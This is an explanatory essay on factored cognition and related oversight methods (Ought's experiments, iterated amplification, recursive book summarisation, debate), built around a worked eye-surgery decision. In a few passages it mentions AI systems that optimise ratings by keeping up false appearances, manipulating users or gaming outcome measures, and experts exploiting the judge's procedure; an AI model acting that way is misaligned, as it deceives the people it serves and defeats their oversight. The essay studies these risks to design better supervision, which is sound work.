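# Factored cognition: splitting hard questions about what to do into parts that can be checked

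## What problem is splitting questions meant to solve?

Factored cognition is a proposal for answering a hard question by splitting it into many small ones. Separate people or machine learning models answer these, each seeing only a little of the whole. AI safety researchers have studied it since about 2018 as a way to train and supervise AI systems on work that no single person can check. From early on, one use they had in mind was giving advice, which means answering normative questions, about what someone should do or which option is better, rather than factual ones.

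Ought, the non-profit that ran the early experiments on factored cognition, gave a 2019 talk called *Delegating open-ended cognitive work*, whose main example is the choice between laser eye surgery and glasses. A good answer depends on facts such as how risky the operation is, what it costs and what it saves. It also depends on the person's preferences, since some people hate glasses and others barely notice theirs, and on how that person weighs different kinds of reasons, such as years of convenience against a small chance of lasting harm.

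A clinical trial can establish the complication rate within a margin of error. A person's preferences are also facts of a sort, and that person usually knows them best, though people do misjudge what they will mind in five years. But two people could agree on every figure, dislike their glasses equally, and still decide differently because one of them gives a rare bad outcome far more weight. It is hard to say what further measurement would show that either was mistaken. This weighing makes the question as a whole normative, even though most of the work of answering it is finding things out.

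Many ordinary questions are mixed in this way. Ought listed several, including whether to buy a house or pay off a student loan, whether to take a job that does good now or one that teaches useful skills, and whether it is really that bad to eat so much bread. Even the bread question depends on what "that bad" means as well as on nutrition.

### What a model needs in order to learn

A machine learning model is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers. Training sets these numbers automatically, through many small changes towards values that give better output. Someone or something has to supply the standard for what counts as better.

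In learning from examples (supervised learning), developers collect inputs paired with good outputs, such as photographs with correct labels or questions with well-written answers. The model produces its own output, and the training program measures how far it is from the example and adjusts the model to reduce the difference. In learning from rewards (reinforcement learning), the model tries something and receives a score instead of an example to copy, and the training program adjusts the model to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. The score can come from a rule, as in a game, or from people's ratings. When it comes from ratings, people rate a sample of outputs, a second model learns to predict their ratings, and those predictions serve as the reward.

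Training a model on examples and training it with rewards both require a person or procedure that can recognise a good answer. With examples, someone has to write or select good answers before training starts. With rewards, they have to recognise a good answer but don't have to be able to write one. If they mistake persuasive answers for good ones, training will make the model more persuasive.

In *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018) sorted tasks by who or what can supply the training signal. A short program can score a game of Go, and a person can label an image or judge whether a car is driving well. But they argued that one person can't set economic policy, design a transit system or manage the security of a large computer network, and can't take in enough of the situation to judge an AI system that does.

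Developers then tend to pick something measurable that usually goes along with the real goal. Christiano and colleagues gave the example of using satisfaction ratings in place of long-term benefit to society. A system that optimises the ratings hard enough may keep up false appearances or manipulate users into rating it highly. Ought's example was Facebook's news feed, which could only optimise measurable things such as time on the page, and so kept people scrolling whether or not they benefited.

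### Closed and open-ended tasks

Ought traced the difficulty to the kind of task. In a closed task, anyone can easily check for success. Counting the territory on the board shows who won at Go, a company's accounts show whether its revenue went up, and a payment shows whether Bob was convinced to buy a book. Ought paired each of these tasks with a similar-sounding open-ended one: designing a great board game, increasing the value a company creates for society, and finding a book that will help Bob. Nobody can get far in finding a helpful book without asking what Bob most needs help with and which ways of helping he would consider best, so working out what success means is a large part of the task. A system that learned only from sales would get good at selling Bob books, whether or not they helped him.

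Not all open-ended questions are normative. Ought also counted "What are the risks in deploying this AI system?" as open-ended, but that question is mostly factual, so people could in principle judge the answer in hindsight. Hindsight may not help them judge the answer to a normative question, or at least may not settle how to weigh the considerations.

Andreas Stuhlmüller, who founded Ought, drew a similar contrast in a May 2018 presentation on its work. Go has a clear task (choose a move), data (recorded human games) and an objective (win), but none of these is obvious for deliberation. He proposed question-answering as the task and records of people reasoning in small explicit steps as the data. The objective would be to choose the steps that people would endorse after deliberation. He noticed that this is circular, because the training target depends partly on deliberation, which the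 training is meant to improve. The target resembles what philosophers call reflective equilibrium, the state a person reaches by revising their principles and their judgements about particular cases in light of each other until they fit together.

Ought doubts that paying experts by results would work for open-ended questions, first because the results can take years to arrive and can be hard to interpret. Ten years after eye surgery, a patient knows how well she sees, but not how ten years with glasses would have gone. Even if the surgery turned out badly, it may have been a sensible risk. A model that had to wait for this kind of feedback would also learn very slowly.

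The other problem is that the expert knows more than the judge, the person or model that decides which answer is better. That is why people consult experts. Suppose one expert advises against the surgery because the risk of complications outweighs the benefits, and another advises for it because over ten years it will save more money and time than it takes. Both sound sensible to a judge who knows little about eyes and so can't check the reasoning.

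The judge also can't assume that the expert wants to help. Donors to cancer research, for example, may want researchers to rule out dead ends quickly, while the researchers also want papers and careers. For design purposes, Ought assumed that the expert, human or machine, works only for the judge's score. The problem is then to set up the scoring so that such an expert gives the same help as one who wants to help.

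### The proposal

Factored cognition is Ought's name for solving a problem by combining many small and mostly independent pieces of thinking, each done with little context. In the thought experiment in Ought's *Factored Cognition*, a person has 15 minutes at a computer and 100 assistants. The assistants are copies of her with 15 minutes of thinking time each, and they work so fast that their answers come back at once. Each assistant also has 100 assistants. The group has 10,100 assistants and about 2,500 hours of thinking to draw on, but nobody thinks for more than 15 minutes and hardly anyone sees more than a fragment of the problem. The hope is that a person who could never judge the whole answer can judge each piece, and that the judged pieces together supply the examples or rewards that training needs. For the eye surgery, one piece might be checking a list of relevant factors against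 a clinical trial.

Stuhlmüller also wanted small steps because developers who reward only final results have little control over how a system reaches its decisions. He thought that whether a system is really working on the intended task depends on how it reaches them. If a system is built from steps that people endorse, a bad outcome would have to come from a series of steps that people had found acceptable individually. He called this a better place to start, though far from a guarantee. He also hoped that developers could put off hard problems, such as how a machine should learn values, and build systems that are as uncertain about them as people are. This matters for normative questions because developers will be training systems before ethics is settled.

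This assumes that thinking can be split into such pieces without losing what matters. Stuhlmüller treated that as an open question that experiments with people could help answer.

### Ought's attempt to test it

The proposal grew out of work by Paul Christiano, then at OpenAI, on a training method called amplification. The method lets a person delegate sub-questions to copies of the model being trained, then trains the model on the combined answer. Christiano and his co-authors remarked in passing that deciding how to combine the sub-answers "usually involves both facts and value judgments". Their own tests left no room for value judgments, because they used five toy computing problems with a hand-written program in place of the person. They said explicitly that these tests did not show whether people can split up interesting real-world tasks.

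Ought set out to study that with human participants. The new organisation received $525,000 in May 2018 from Open Philanthropy, a large philanthropic funder (*Ought — General Support (2018)*). Christiano also gave money and sat on the board. By July 2018, Ought had two software prototypes for building trees of questions and answers, but had run only informal trials with single users (Ought 2018). In a separate project, participants judged how likely various political statements were to be true, with more time to think at each round. That is probably the closest Ought came to politically contested material, though the questions were factual.

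Until March 2019, Ought had participants split up a task and carry out the parts. After that, experts supplied complete answers and participants split up the work of judging them, which Ought called factored evaluation. Ought's *What we do and why* (2019) gives several reasons for the switch, including that checking is often easier than doing. For example, confirming a Sudoku solution takes less effort than finding it. It isn't clear how far this comparison applies to advice. Anyone can check a finished Sudoku against the rules, but there are no such rules for checking an answer to "What career should I pursue?", which the same update gives as an example of the questions Ought wanted to help with.

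The experiments used reading comprehension. Two experts read a music review and answered a question about it. A judge who had not read the review, and could read at most 650 characters, had to decide which expert was answering honestly. People played the experts because machine learning could not yet answer complex questions in ordinary language. It can now, but the judge still has to identify the honest answer without having read the text.

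In the 2019 talk, Ought said it planned to widen the gap between judge and expert in later experiments, from articles to whole books, then to everything a Google search can reach, and eventually to deep expertise that the judge could never catch up with. It also planned to make the questions more subjective. It chose to start with questions that have right and wrong answers, and would then move on to "what people ought to do or would like to do, based on their preferences".

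Ought does not appear to have published any experiment of that kind. In October 2019, a few months after the talk, it reported that it had not yet shown that factored evaluation works reliably, even for reading comprehension. The experiments stopped at the end of 2019, according to the post introducing Ought's next project (Ought 2020). The one experiment it wrote up in full, published in January 2020, was about claims concerning film reviews, such as "The film takes a progressive stance on gender relations" (Ought 2020). Judging that claim takes some interpretation, but it is a claim about what a reviewer wrote, and experts who had read the review supplied the right answer. Neither Ought's list of the project's outputs, which runs to September 2022, nor its list of updates, which runs to 2023, includes an experiment on what anyone should do.

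Participants may have tried normative questions informally, but the published experiments cover only the easier questions in the progression that the talk laid out. The method already had problems with those, as participants disagreed a lot about whether individual steps in an argument were valid. That may be why the experiments didn't go on to normative questions.

From 2020 the team focused on Elicit, a software tool that first helped forecasters and later helped researchers review scientific literature. Ought described Elicit's design as an implementation of factored cognition because it supervises the steps of the reasoning as well as the result. Ought (2023) announced in September that Elicit had become a separate public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated social purpose. Ought sold its intellectual property to the company, most of the staff moved there, and Elicit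 raised $9 million. The board expected Ought's own operations to be "minimal for the next few years" and said that Ought might resume activities if Elicit returned profits to its investors.

Elicit announced in February 2025 that it had raised another $22 million and would expand from academic research into decision-making by organisations. In August 2026, two of its staff presented shared projects in which several researchers and AI agents work together (Mohanty and Annamalai, 2026, *AI-powered research is now multiplayer*). The company's home page advertises a search over 138 million academic papers, and Elicit promises reports with a citation for every claim. Someone deciding about eye surgery could use it to find the trials on complications. Ought had planned to deal later with the question of how much those complications should count against ten years without glasses.

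## How is a question about what to do split into questions someone can check?

In the design that Ought presented in May 2018, each question has its own workspace, an on-screen page with the question at the top and room for notes below. One person works on the question and can write notes, reply, or ask sub-questions. A different person answers each sub-question in a new workspace, with the same three actions available, and the answer then appears in the first person's workspace.

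Ought's *A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification* illustrates this design with 351 × 5,019. The first user asks helpers for 300 × 5,019 and 50 × 5,019, and gets back 1,505,700 and 250,950. She then has another helper add those two numbers and one more 5,019, and replies with the total, 1,761,669. Any of the helpers could have split their own question further. This produces a question tree, with the main question at the top, layers of sub-questions below it, and leaf questions at the bottom that are simple enough for someone to answer directly.

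Less mechanical problems need pieces about as small. Ought's *Scalable mechanisms for solving cognitive tasks* lists some that one user could manage, such as reading three sentences and saying whether the first two imply the third, or finding one way the first step of a plan could go wrong.

### Time limits, budgets and pointers

Each user has only a short time, for instance 15 minutes, but may have to wait hours for the answer to a sub-question. If the organisers stopped her clock while she waited, she could go on thinking about the problem beyond her limit. Ought preferred to hand the workspace to a new user when an answer arrived. The new user has only the notes to go on, so the group loses anything the first user worked out but didn't write down.

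A budget limits the size of the tree. Suppose the user with the main question has 60 of these 15-minute turns and allows up to 20 for finding out which factors matter. If the people on that branch use only 12, she has 48 left for everything else. Ought wasn't confident that this was the right arrangement, and its *Networks of Workspaces*, a proposal for a practical version of the design, lists budgets among its open questions. With a normative question, dividing the budget already takes some judgement about what matters, because a user who assigns 40 turns to prices and two to complications will get a much better answer about prices than about complications.

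Users refer to long documents through pointers, which work like links. A user can't work through a 60-page clinical trial in 15 minutes, but can ask "What does this trial report about glare at night?" and attach a pointer to it. The next user opens as much of the trial as she needs, perhaps a page at a time, and can send someone else a pointer to one passage. Replies can contain pointers too, so a one-line answer can refer to a long list or an essay.

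A user can also pass a pointer on without opening it. If her task is to compare two options on every factor in a list, she can send each factor to a different person without reading the factors herself. She would do the same whether the options were houses or jobs. Ought wanted this because software could then record how a person handled a step and reuse that record whenever the same step came up, even if the pointers referred to something else.

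### Why each workspace is isolated

A user sees her question, the notes in her workspace and the answers to her sub-questions. She sees material from other workspaces only if someone passes it to her. Ought limited what users see mainly to keep them from building up an understanding of the problem that nobody has recorded. If a consultant worked on the eye-surgery question for a month, her advice would depend on impressions formed along the way, which neither a judge nor a model in training could see. A user who has 15 minutes and one page can't form many such impressions, and anyone checking her step can look at the same page.

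Each user brings her own knowledge and beliefs to a workspace. Ought assumed that all users were well motivated and had the same background knowledge, and it treated a user as a function that turns one piece of text into another. Under these assumptions, it makes no difference who gets which workspace. Ought acknowledged in its 2018 presentation that people obviously aren't identical. Their differences hardly matter in arithmetic, but the answer to "How much should a small chance of lasting harm count?" will depend on who gets the workspace, unless the question specifies whose standards to apply.

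Isolation also makes the wording of sub-questions very important. Someone who gets the question "How bad is glare at night?" can't know that the person who asked the original question drives a taxi on night shifts unless the previous user mentioned it. Ought considered letting users inspect the rest of the tree, for example to find out which unit to answer in. They would have to inspect a large tree piece by piece too.

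Ought expected particular trouble with problems that people normally solve by learning concepts over a long time. A reader halfway through a mathematics textbook can solve the next exercise because she has done the earlier ones, but nobody in the tree has had that practice. An experienced eye surgeon's sense of which patients will be unhappy after surgery may also depend on long practice.

### Producing an answer and judging an answer

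In the multiplication example, users produce the answer themselves, whereas in factored evaluation they judge answers from experts. Ought explained the difference with a grammar exercise. A participant producing an answer lists all the nouns in a sentence, while one judging answers decides whether "dog" or "cat" better answers the question of what the nouns are.

In factored evaluation, a judge who can't choose between two answers asks an easier sub-question. Experts propose two answers to that question too, and another judge chooses between them, asking further sub-questions if necessary. This continues until a judge can choose without help.

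In Ought's eye-surgery example, the judge can't tell which expert to believe, so she asks which factors she should consider. One expert's list begins with fraud and mutations, the other's with appearance and effectiveness, and someone who knows nothing about the subject may find it hard to say which is better. So the judge of that question asks which factors the ten most relevant Reddit posts discuss. One expert answers "appearance, cost, risk of complications" and the other "fraud, cancer risk". A judge can read the posts and pick the answer that matches them. A similar sub-question covers the most recent clinical trial. Once judges have answered both sub-questions, choosing between the two original lists is much easier.

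If the experts agree about prices, the judge can skip that branch and save her budget for the points on which they differ. Ought moved towards this arrangement partly because producing answers took enormous trees. In a December progress update, Ought (2018) described bringing in "oracles", users with unlimited budgets and all the background information, to answer the less informative sub-questions directly. The other participants could then concentrate on the branches that would show whether splitting works. Ought later noted that if opponents of the method choose which branches to open, and win when they find one where splitting fails, the set-up is close to factored evaluation. Trees still grew large with judging, and one ran for over two months without reaching an answer.

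### The eye-surgery question, down to the leaves

Suppose Dana wants to know whether to have laser eye surgery or keep wearing glasses. Ought's version of the question has three main sub-questions: which factors she should consider, how the two options compare on those factors, and what she should decide given the comparisons. The table shows how these are split further, down to the leaves. Dana and all the answers are invented, and the answers are not medical estimates.

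| Leaf question | Invented answer | Kind of leaf | Who could check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which factors do the ten most relevant Reddit posts and the latest clinical trial mention? | Cost, the nuisance of glasses, lasting glare at night | Factual | Anyone who reads them |
| What does the surgery cost? | $4,000 | Factual | Anyone with the clinic's price list |
| What will glasses cost over ten years? | $3,000 | Factual | Anyone with an optician's prices and Dana's old receipts |
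| How often does the surgery cause lasting glare? | In 2 of 100 patients | Factual | Someone who can read a clinical trial |
| What would Dana pay to be free of glasses? | $400 a year | Report of preference | Dana |
| What would Dana pay to be free of lasting glare? | $5,000 a year | Report of preference | Dana, though she has never had it |
| How heavily should a small chance of lasting harm count, relative to its average cost? | A weight of 1 | Weighing judgement | Nobody can look it up; Dana can say whether she stands by it |

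Over ten years, the surgery costs $1,000 more than glasses. Being free of glasses for that time is worth $4,000 to Dana. Ten years of glare would be as bad for her as losing $50,000, and 2 patients in 100 get it, so the average cost of the risk is 2/100 × $50,000 = $1,000. If *w* is the weight on that risk, the surgery comes out ahead by

$4,000 − $1,000 − *w* × $1,000 = $3,000 − *w* × $1,000.

With a weight of 1, the surgery is $2,000 better, so the tree's answer is that Dana should have it. But she may think this kind of harm should count for more than its average, because it would be permanent and would come from an operation she chose and didn't need. If she gives it a weight of 4, the surgery is $1,000 worse and she should keep her glasses. The recommendation flips at a weight of 3, even though the prices, the trial results and Dana's dislike of her glasses stay the same.

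This leaves out a lot, such as patients who still need glasses after the operation. It also assumes that someone can set the weight separately from everything else and then add up the results, which people may not be able to do when making moral judgements.

The factual leaves are the easiest to check. A price takes a minute to look up. To check the rate of glare, someone has to find a good trial and decide whether its patients resemble Dana, and each of those tasks could become a sub-question.

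With the preference leaves, the difficulty is that the person who knows the answer is outside the tree. Ought's *A set of tasks for evaluating scalable problem solving* includes the question "Which airbnb should I stay at?" partly because users would have to ask the asker a limited number of follow-up questions. They can't all write to her independently, because each message changes the conversation for the others. One of Ought's solutions was a pointer to the asker that nobody can copy, so that only one user at a time can message her. Another was to give the whole tree a transcript of the conversation so far, have it choose the next message, and run it again when she replies. With either solution, Dana can say how much her glasses bother her. But she has never had lasting glare, so it would also help to ask people who have it. Their reports are evidence of how glare would affect her, though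 she might react differently.

If Dana only means that she is cautious by temperament, the weighing judgement is one more preference, and she can report it like the others. But she may be asking whether she *should* let a 2 in 100 chance put her off, and reporting how much it does put her off won't answer that. Other people can help, for example by pointing out that she happily accepts bigger risks when she skis. A user could also ask for the best argument for counting permanent harm extra, and then ask how strong that argument is, as judges do in another of Ought's examples. Someone still has to judge the argument's strength at the end of that branch. Ought counted weighing considerations among the things a person can do in 15 minutes at a computer, along with looking up facts and doing calculations. That seems right, but a second person who redoes a weighing can't expect to get the same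 result, as they could with a calculation.

Users also have to weigh factors higher up in the tree, where this is easier to overlook. Anyone can check which factors ten Reddit posts mention, but the question above that leaf is which factors Dana should consider. To answer it, a user has to decide whether the posts mention the right ones. Leaving a factor out amounts to giving it a weight of zero. If Dana drives a taxi at night, she might lose her job because of glare, and ten posts by other people may not mention that.

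Even so, the split makes it easier to see what a disagreement is about. If Dana's sister thinks the surgery is a mistake, they can go through the leaves to find out whether the sister has read about a higher rate of glare or gives glare more weight. The Cold Takes blog essay *Bayesian Mindset* describes the same advantage for decisions in general. People who separate their probabilities from their values can see which they disagree about, and can settle some arguments about probabilities by tracking whose predictions come true.

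This tree could also be used for factored evaluation. If the expert who favours surgery and the expert who favours glasses accept every figure in the table except the weight, the judge can skip the price lists and the trial and decide only whether she prefers a weight of 1 or 4. If the experts disagreed about the rate of glare instead, a judge who can read the trial could settle it.

### Asking how to split the question

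Most people know how to break up a long multiplication, but it is less obvious how to break up "Should I get laser eye surgery?" Ought wanted users to be able to delegate the choice of how to split a question, too. A user can first ask "What approach should we take?" and then ask someone else what result the approach gives. The more of her budget she spends on the first sub-question, the more the approach may change. She can even ask how to find an approach. Ought thought that delegating the split was in some ways the most important use of the tree, because users who always choose the split themselves are unlikely to get very good answers to hard problems.

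The taxonomy page gives the example of estimating how many US dimes would fill a bathtub. The user asks for a few different approaches, gets a pointer to a list of five, and has other people try each one. If four of the estimates are close together and one is a thousand times larger, that one is probably wrong.

Two approaches to Dana's question can give opposite answers even if neither contains a mistake. One adds up the pros and cons, as above. The other rules out any optional operation with more than a 1 in 100 chance of lasting harm, which excludes the surgery at the invented rate of 2 in 100, without considering the weights. So the choice of approach is partly a normative question too. Users can ask how to choose between approaches, but at some point one of them has to decide.

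Experts could exploit this in factored evaluation. Paul Christiano and William Saunders, a researcher at Ought, suggested that judges always ask the experts which procedure to use to decide between their answers, and then follow it. The expert who favours glasses could propose the 1 in 100 rule, and the expert who favours surgery could propose adding up costs and benefits. The judge would then choose between two procedures instead of two answers. That might be easier, since she could consider the rule without thinking about eyes. Ought collected several such strategies and didn't think any was sufficient on its own.

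Ought also pointed out that its scheme can run any algorithm. Its users could simulate a Turing machine, a theoretical computer that reads and writes symbols one at a time on a long tape and can carry out any computation an ordinary computer can. Each user could do one step by reading the current symbol, following the rule for it and moving along the tape. With pointers to keep track of the tape, a long enough series of users could run any program without understanding it. So if some program answers a question well, a big enough group of people with 15 minutes each could produce the same answers.

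But somebody has to come up with the program first. Ought concluded that if the scheme can't solve a problem, it will be because users couldn't find the right program by combining short tasks. For normative questions, people may also disagree about which program is right. Users can calculate $3,000 − *w* × $1,000 as easily with a weight of 4 as with a weight of 1, but being able to calculate it doesn't help them choose the weight or decide whether to use this formula.

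In notes he later added to the 2018 presentation, Stuhlmüller wrote that its examples involved "a bit of a sleight of hand". They show fairly concrete splits, such as estimating a quantity from estimates of its parts. For problems far beyond what a user could handle alone, users would effectively have to specify general methods for learning and for reasoning with concepts, which he thought would be harder to get right. The examples of choosing an approach were also rather thin. In an online discussion, Stuhlmüller said that one such tree contained little more than the screenshot showed, and that Ought planned to build fuller versions.

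A group can split a question sensibly and still fail when it puts the answers back together. *Getting the Picture* (Akerlof, Holden and Li, 2026) proposes an economic theory of people who can think about and connect only a limited number of pieces of information at once. Someone deciding whether to refinance a mortgage, for example, may have all the relevant facts and not see what they imply. Ought deliberately puts its users in this position. Suppose Dana's clinic is cheap because it has an old laser, which is also why so many of its patients get glare. The users who looked up the price and the glare have both answered correctly, but someone has to see the two answers together and wonder whether they are connected before anyone suggests a different clinic.

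The user at the top has the most influence over how the question is split. She can make her own task smaller by delegating more of it, but has to decide what to delegate, and a bad split there can spoil the whole answer however well everyone else works. Ought's remedy was to keep all workspaces open after the first reply. A workspace could start with the answer "I don't know", which later users would gradually improve. When one of them changed an answer, the software would mark the workspaces that relied on it as out of date. If Dana changed her weight from 1 to 4, someone would have to redo the final comparison but not reread the trial. This makes a bad split easier to repair if a later user notices it.

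Ought at first expected participants to discover good ways of splitting questions if it gave them a game with clear rules and told them when they had won. They found some, but many suited only the rules of that game and the music reviews it used. By October 2019 Ought had decided that its own staff should work out the strategies. It thought this needed a few people's concentrated attention, and that some background in probability and logic would help.

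## How would split questions be used to train a model?

A tree of 15-minute turns is far too slow to build every time someone wants advice. If each of the 10,000 assistants at the bottom of Ought's thought experiment had 100 assistants of their own, there would be 1,010,100 assistants, who would spend about 250,000 hours (roughly 126 years of full-time work) on one question. Another level would multiply that by about 100. Stuhlmüller pointed out in his 2018 talk that automating individual steps doesn't help enough when a tree grows like this. If software did 90% of the steps, people would still have to do about 100,000.

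Software that replaces whole branches would help more. Christiano's method, iterated amplification, trains a model to immediately give the answer that a branch would have reached slowly. This step is called distillation. The person can then answer harder questions with copies of the new model as her assistants, and her answers become the training examples for the next round.

### The training loop

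In the pseudocode below, `amplify` is the procedure in which a person answers a question with the model's help. Christiano and colleagues write it as Amplify^H(X), where H is the human and X is the model.

```
amplify(person, model, question):
    notes = question
    repeat a few times:
        sub_question = the person's next sub-question, given notes
        sub_answer   = the answer of a copy of model to sub_question
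        add sub_question and sub_answer to notes
    return the person's answer, given notes

model = an untrained model
repeat many times:
    question = a question from the training set

    either (imitation):
        target = amplify(person, model, question)
        adjust model towards giving target as its answer

    or (reward):
        a, b   = two answers by model to question
        better = amplify(person, model, "Which answer is better, a or b?")
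        adjust model towards giving answers like better
```

At first the model's answers are random, so the person ignores them and answers what she can on her own. The model learns to copy those simple answers. She can then use the model's answers to simple questions to answer slightly harder ones, which the model learns next.

Suppose the first model imitates a person working alone, the second imitates a person with 100 copies of the first, and the third imitates a person with 100 copies of the second. A person with 100 copies of the third model can then do the work of the three-level tree with its million assistants. If each model needed 10,000 example questions (an invented figure) at 15 minutes each, people would spend 7,500 hours on the training, a small fraction of what the full tree would take for one question. Christiano and colleagues reduced the human work further by training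 a second model to predict which sub-questions the person would ask and how she would combine the answers. That model then produced most of the training data in her place.

The two options in the loop correspond to learning from examples and learning from rewards. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) calls the first imitative amplification. For the second, developers would normally have a separate model predict the tree's preferences, as they do with people's ratings. Christiano and colleagues tested only imitation but suspected that many important applications would use rewards.

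The choice between imitation and rewards matters for normative questions, because people in the tree may disagree. Suppose that 60% of the people who answer training questions like Dana's give the risk of lasting glare a weight of 1, and 40% give it a weight of 4. A model that imitates them perfectly will recommend the surgery in about 60% of its replies and glasses in the rest. With rewards, the surgery wins 60% of the comparisons, so a model that maximises its average reward will recommend it nearly every time. Dana would not learn from either model that the answer depends on the weight. A more useful answer would be that the surgery makes sense for someone who gives the risk a weight below 3, but training will produce this answer only if people in the tree write such answers or prefer them.

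Christiano and colleagues considered how a model would learn to make value judgements. In their example, a person compares two designs for a public transit system. Copies of the model estimate the costs, work out which groups of passengers each design serves badly, and look for risks. The person decides how to compare the benefits, which risks are acceptable, and how much to care about distant costs relative to immediate ones. They hope the model will learn to make these judgements too, and eventually help to combine the considerations. A model trained on people's earlier judgements would then influence later ones. If the people in the first rounds neglected passengers who can't climb stairs, nothing in the training loop itself would correct that.

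The experiments in the same paper avoided this problem because each task came with a correct method of splitting. In one task, the model had to find where an item ends up after many rounds of the same shuffle of 64 items. It could look up the result of only a single round directly. A program stood in for the person and split, say, 20 rounds into two lots of 10, and those into lots of 5. The model used about twice as much computation per question as a comparison model that was given the correct answers, but learned this and four similar tasks almost as quickly. The comparison model needed tens of millions of examples, whereas amplification called the splitting program between 6,000 and 24,000 times per task.

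So the loop can be stable, and learning how to split a problem can take far fewer examples than learning to solve it. But copying introduced errors. In the shuffling task, the model stayed slightly less accurate than the combined system it was imitating, and it did worse on questions that needed more levels of splitting. Researchers could measure these errors because they knew where each item ended up.

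### Why build a tree and then discard it?

After distillation, the model answers directly, without building a tree. A reader of Stuhlmüller's talk found this circular. Stuhlmüller wanted people to reason in small explicit steps because it is hard to teach good reasoning from top-level questions and answers alone. But the tree is too slow to use, so developers train a faster model on the tree's top-level questions and answers. If that is all the model sees, the reader asked, why not get the answers from a small group of experts who talk to each other normally, which would be much more efficient?

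The reader seems to be right about questions that such a group can answer well. But the reader also accepted that splitting makes sense when a task is too hard for a person, and the tree is meant for those tasks. Once a model answers as well as experts do, they can't teach it much. A person working with copies of that model may still do better than one copy, and so give it better answers to learn from. Christiano and colleagues argued that even a small advantage from an inefficient collaboration is enough. If ten copies together do 10% better than one, that is enough for the next round of training.

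They also thought it useful that the model doesn't have to follow the tree's structure. Splitting a problem into independent pieces is often much less efficient than considering it as a whole, and the model can find a shortcut. The tree is there to define which answers are good when there is no other measure.

Discarding the tree weakens Stuhlmüller's argument for building systems from steps that people endorse, because the distilled model has only learned to reproduce the tree's answers and may answer an unfamiliar question in a way the tree never would. Stuhlmüller expected distillation to need more than imitation, including deliberate searches for questions the model fails on and methods for examining its internal workings. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* adds a check in which the person, assisted by the model, inspects the model whenever its training target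 changes.

The reader's objection is stronger for everyday advice than for transit systems. A few sensible people with a free month could probably answer Dana's question at least as well as a tree could. The tree's advantage is that the developers can look at the training answers to see who gave the risk a weight of 1, and why. Dana can't see this once the model is trained. She can ask the model how heavily the risk should count, since it was also trained on sub-questions, and its answer may be 1. But it may not have used that number, or any number, when it recommended the surgery.

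### Supervising the process or the outcome

Developers could keep the tree instead. Ought (2022) described a spectrum of ways to build machine learning systems. At one end, developers optimise the whole system for good final results. At the other, they judge whether each part does the right job and whether the parts fit together sensibly. People already trust some things this way. Engineers expected the James Webb Space Telescope to work because they understood its modules and the plan for unfolding it, even though it had never unfolded in space.

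One of Ought's examples is a system that advises a business. Developers could supervise its outcomes by training it on the returns from past trades, product launches and hires. They could instead supervise its process by training it to choose actions that look good in advance to a person with AI tools for examining them thoroughly. A system in between might leave the choice to people but use a predictor of long-term returns when several options look equally good.

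Ought preferred supervising the process because outcomes are often hard or impossible to collect, and because a capable system may learn to manipulate any measure of them. The first reason applies especially to normative questions, since even a known outcome doesn't settle how someone should have weighed the considerations.

Iterated amplification is somewhere in the middle, because people supervise the steps in the tree but the training program compares only the model's final answer with the tree's. Ought described another arrangement for a search engine, in which developers split the question "Is this result trustworthy?" into questions such as whether the author is an expert, and train a separate network for each. These networks run on every search. In an adviser built like this, one identifiable part would output the weight on glare, and Dana could change that weight.

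Such a system is slower and may also perform worse. Ought conceded that training a whole system for its final results can almost always improve it on any single measure. If developers start with meaningful parts but then adjust all of them to raise an overall score, the parts stop doing separate jobs that anyone can interpret. In image recognition and language processing, systems trained as a whole outperformed the more structured systems that came first. Ought had no method for making structured systems competitive on standard tests. Normative questions have no agreed score, but developers may still train for a score such as user ratings.

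### Summarising books

In 2018, Jan Leike and others proposed recursive reward modelling, which uses trained models to help people rate other models. Developers first train models on tasks that people can rate unaided. Those models then help people rate harder work, and developers use the assisted ratings to train the next model. Someone rating advice about eye surgery, for example, could use one model to summarise a clinical trial and another to check the arithmetic.

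Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021), in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, tried something close to this at OpenAI with novels and other books. They described it as a form of both iterated amplification and recursive reward modelling. A simple program cut each book into short passages, and a version of GPT-3 summarised each one. The program then joined about a dozen summaries at a time for the same model to summarise, and repeated this until one summary covered the book. People wrote example summaries for the model to copy, then compared pairs of its summaries, and the researchers used these comparisons as rewards. Each person looked only at the text the model had been given at that step. The books averaged over 100,000 words, and having people read them in full would have cost more than 50 times as much for each judgement.

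For the final test, two people read each of 40 popular books from 2020 and rated the summaries from 1 to 7. A little over 5% of the best model's summaries got a 6 and over 15% got a 5, scores that human summaries also got. On average, though, the model did much worse than people. Its summaries often read like lists of events. They also scored well below the summaries at individual points in the tree, as errors built up from level to level. Training on the whole tree didn't beat training on the first small part of it, and the last model the team trained on the whole tree was worse than the one before.

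Some errors came from the splitting itself. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, a man asks for the heroine's hand for a dance, but the model saw too little of the chapter to know that and reported a proposal of marriage. This happened even though the researchers had relaxed the isolation by showing the model its summaries of earlier passages. Wu and colleagues also worried that summaries would miss themes that build up through small details, such as growing resentment, because no single detail is important enough to include. Someone who asks whether to leave a partner may have reasons like this.

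The researchers did not distil the tree into a model that reads a book and summarises it in one step. GPT-3 could take in only 2,048 tokens, or pieces of words, at a time, and most of the computation went into the lowest level, so distillation wouldn't have saved much. Later models can read a whole novel at once, but people still can't rate their summaries quickly, so the rating may need to be split into parts.

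The project showed that people can train a model on a task too long for them to check directly. Choosing what matters in a novel also takes judgement. But the program always split the books in the same way, so neither people nor the model had to work out which sub-questions to ask, which is a large part of answering a question like Dana's.

### Debate

Wu and colleagues had the model work through every branch of the tree. In debate, two models argue for rival answers and follow only the branch they disagree about. A judge reads the exchange and picks the winner, and each model is trained to win.

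In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019), Geoffrey Irving and Amanda Askell illustrate this with the choice of a holiday. You ask two models where to go, and one says Alaska while the other says Bali. You know what you like but not much about either place. The first model objects that your passport won't arrive in time for Bali. The second replies that expedited passport service takes only two weeks. The first model has no answer to that, so you choose Bali.

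The first model could instead have said that Bali is too hot, and the second could have replied that you prefer too hot to too cold. The first might then have said that Alaska is pleasantly warm in summer, and lost when the second replied that it is January. If a model could say 100 different things at each turn, three turns would allow a million different debates, but you would read only the three statements in one of them.

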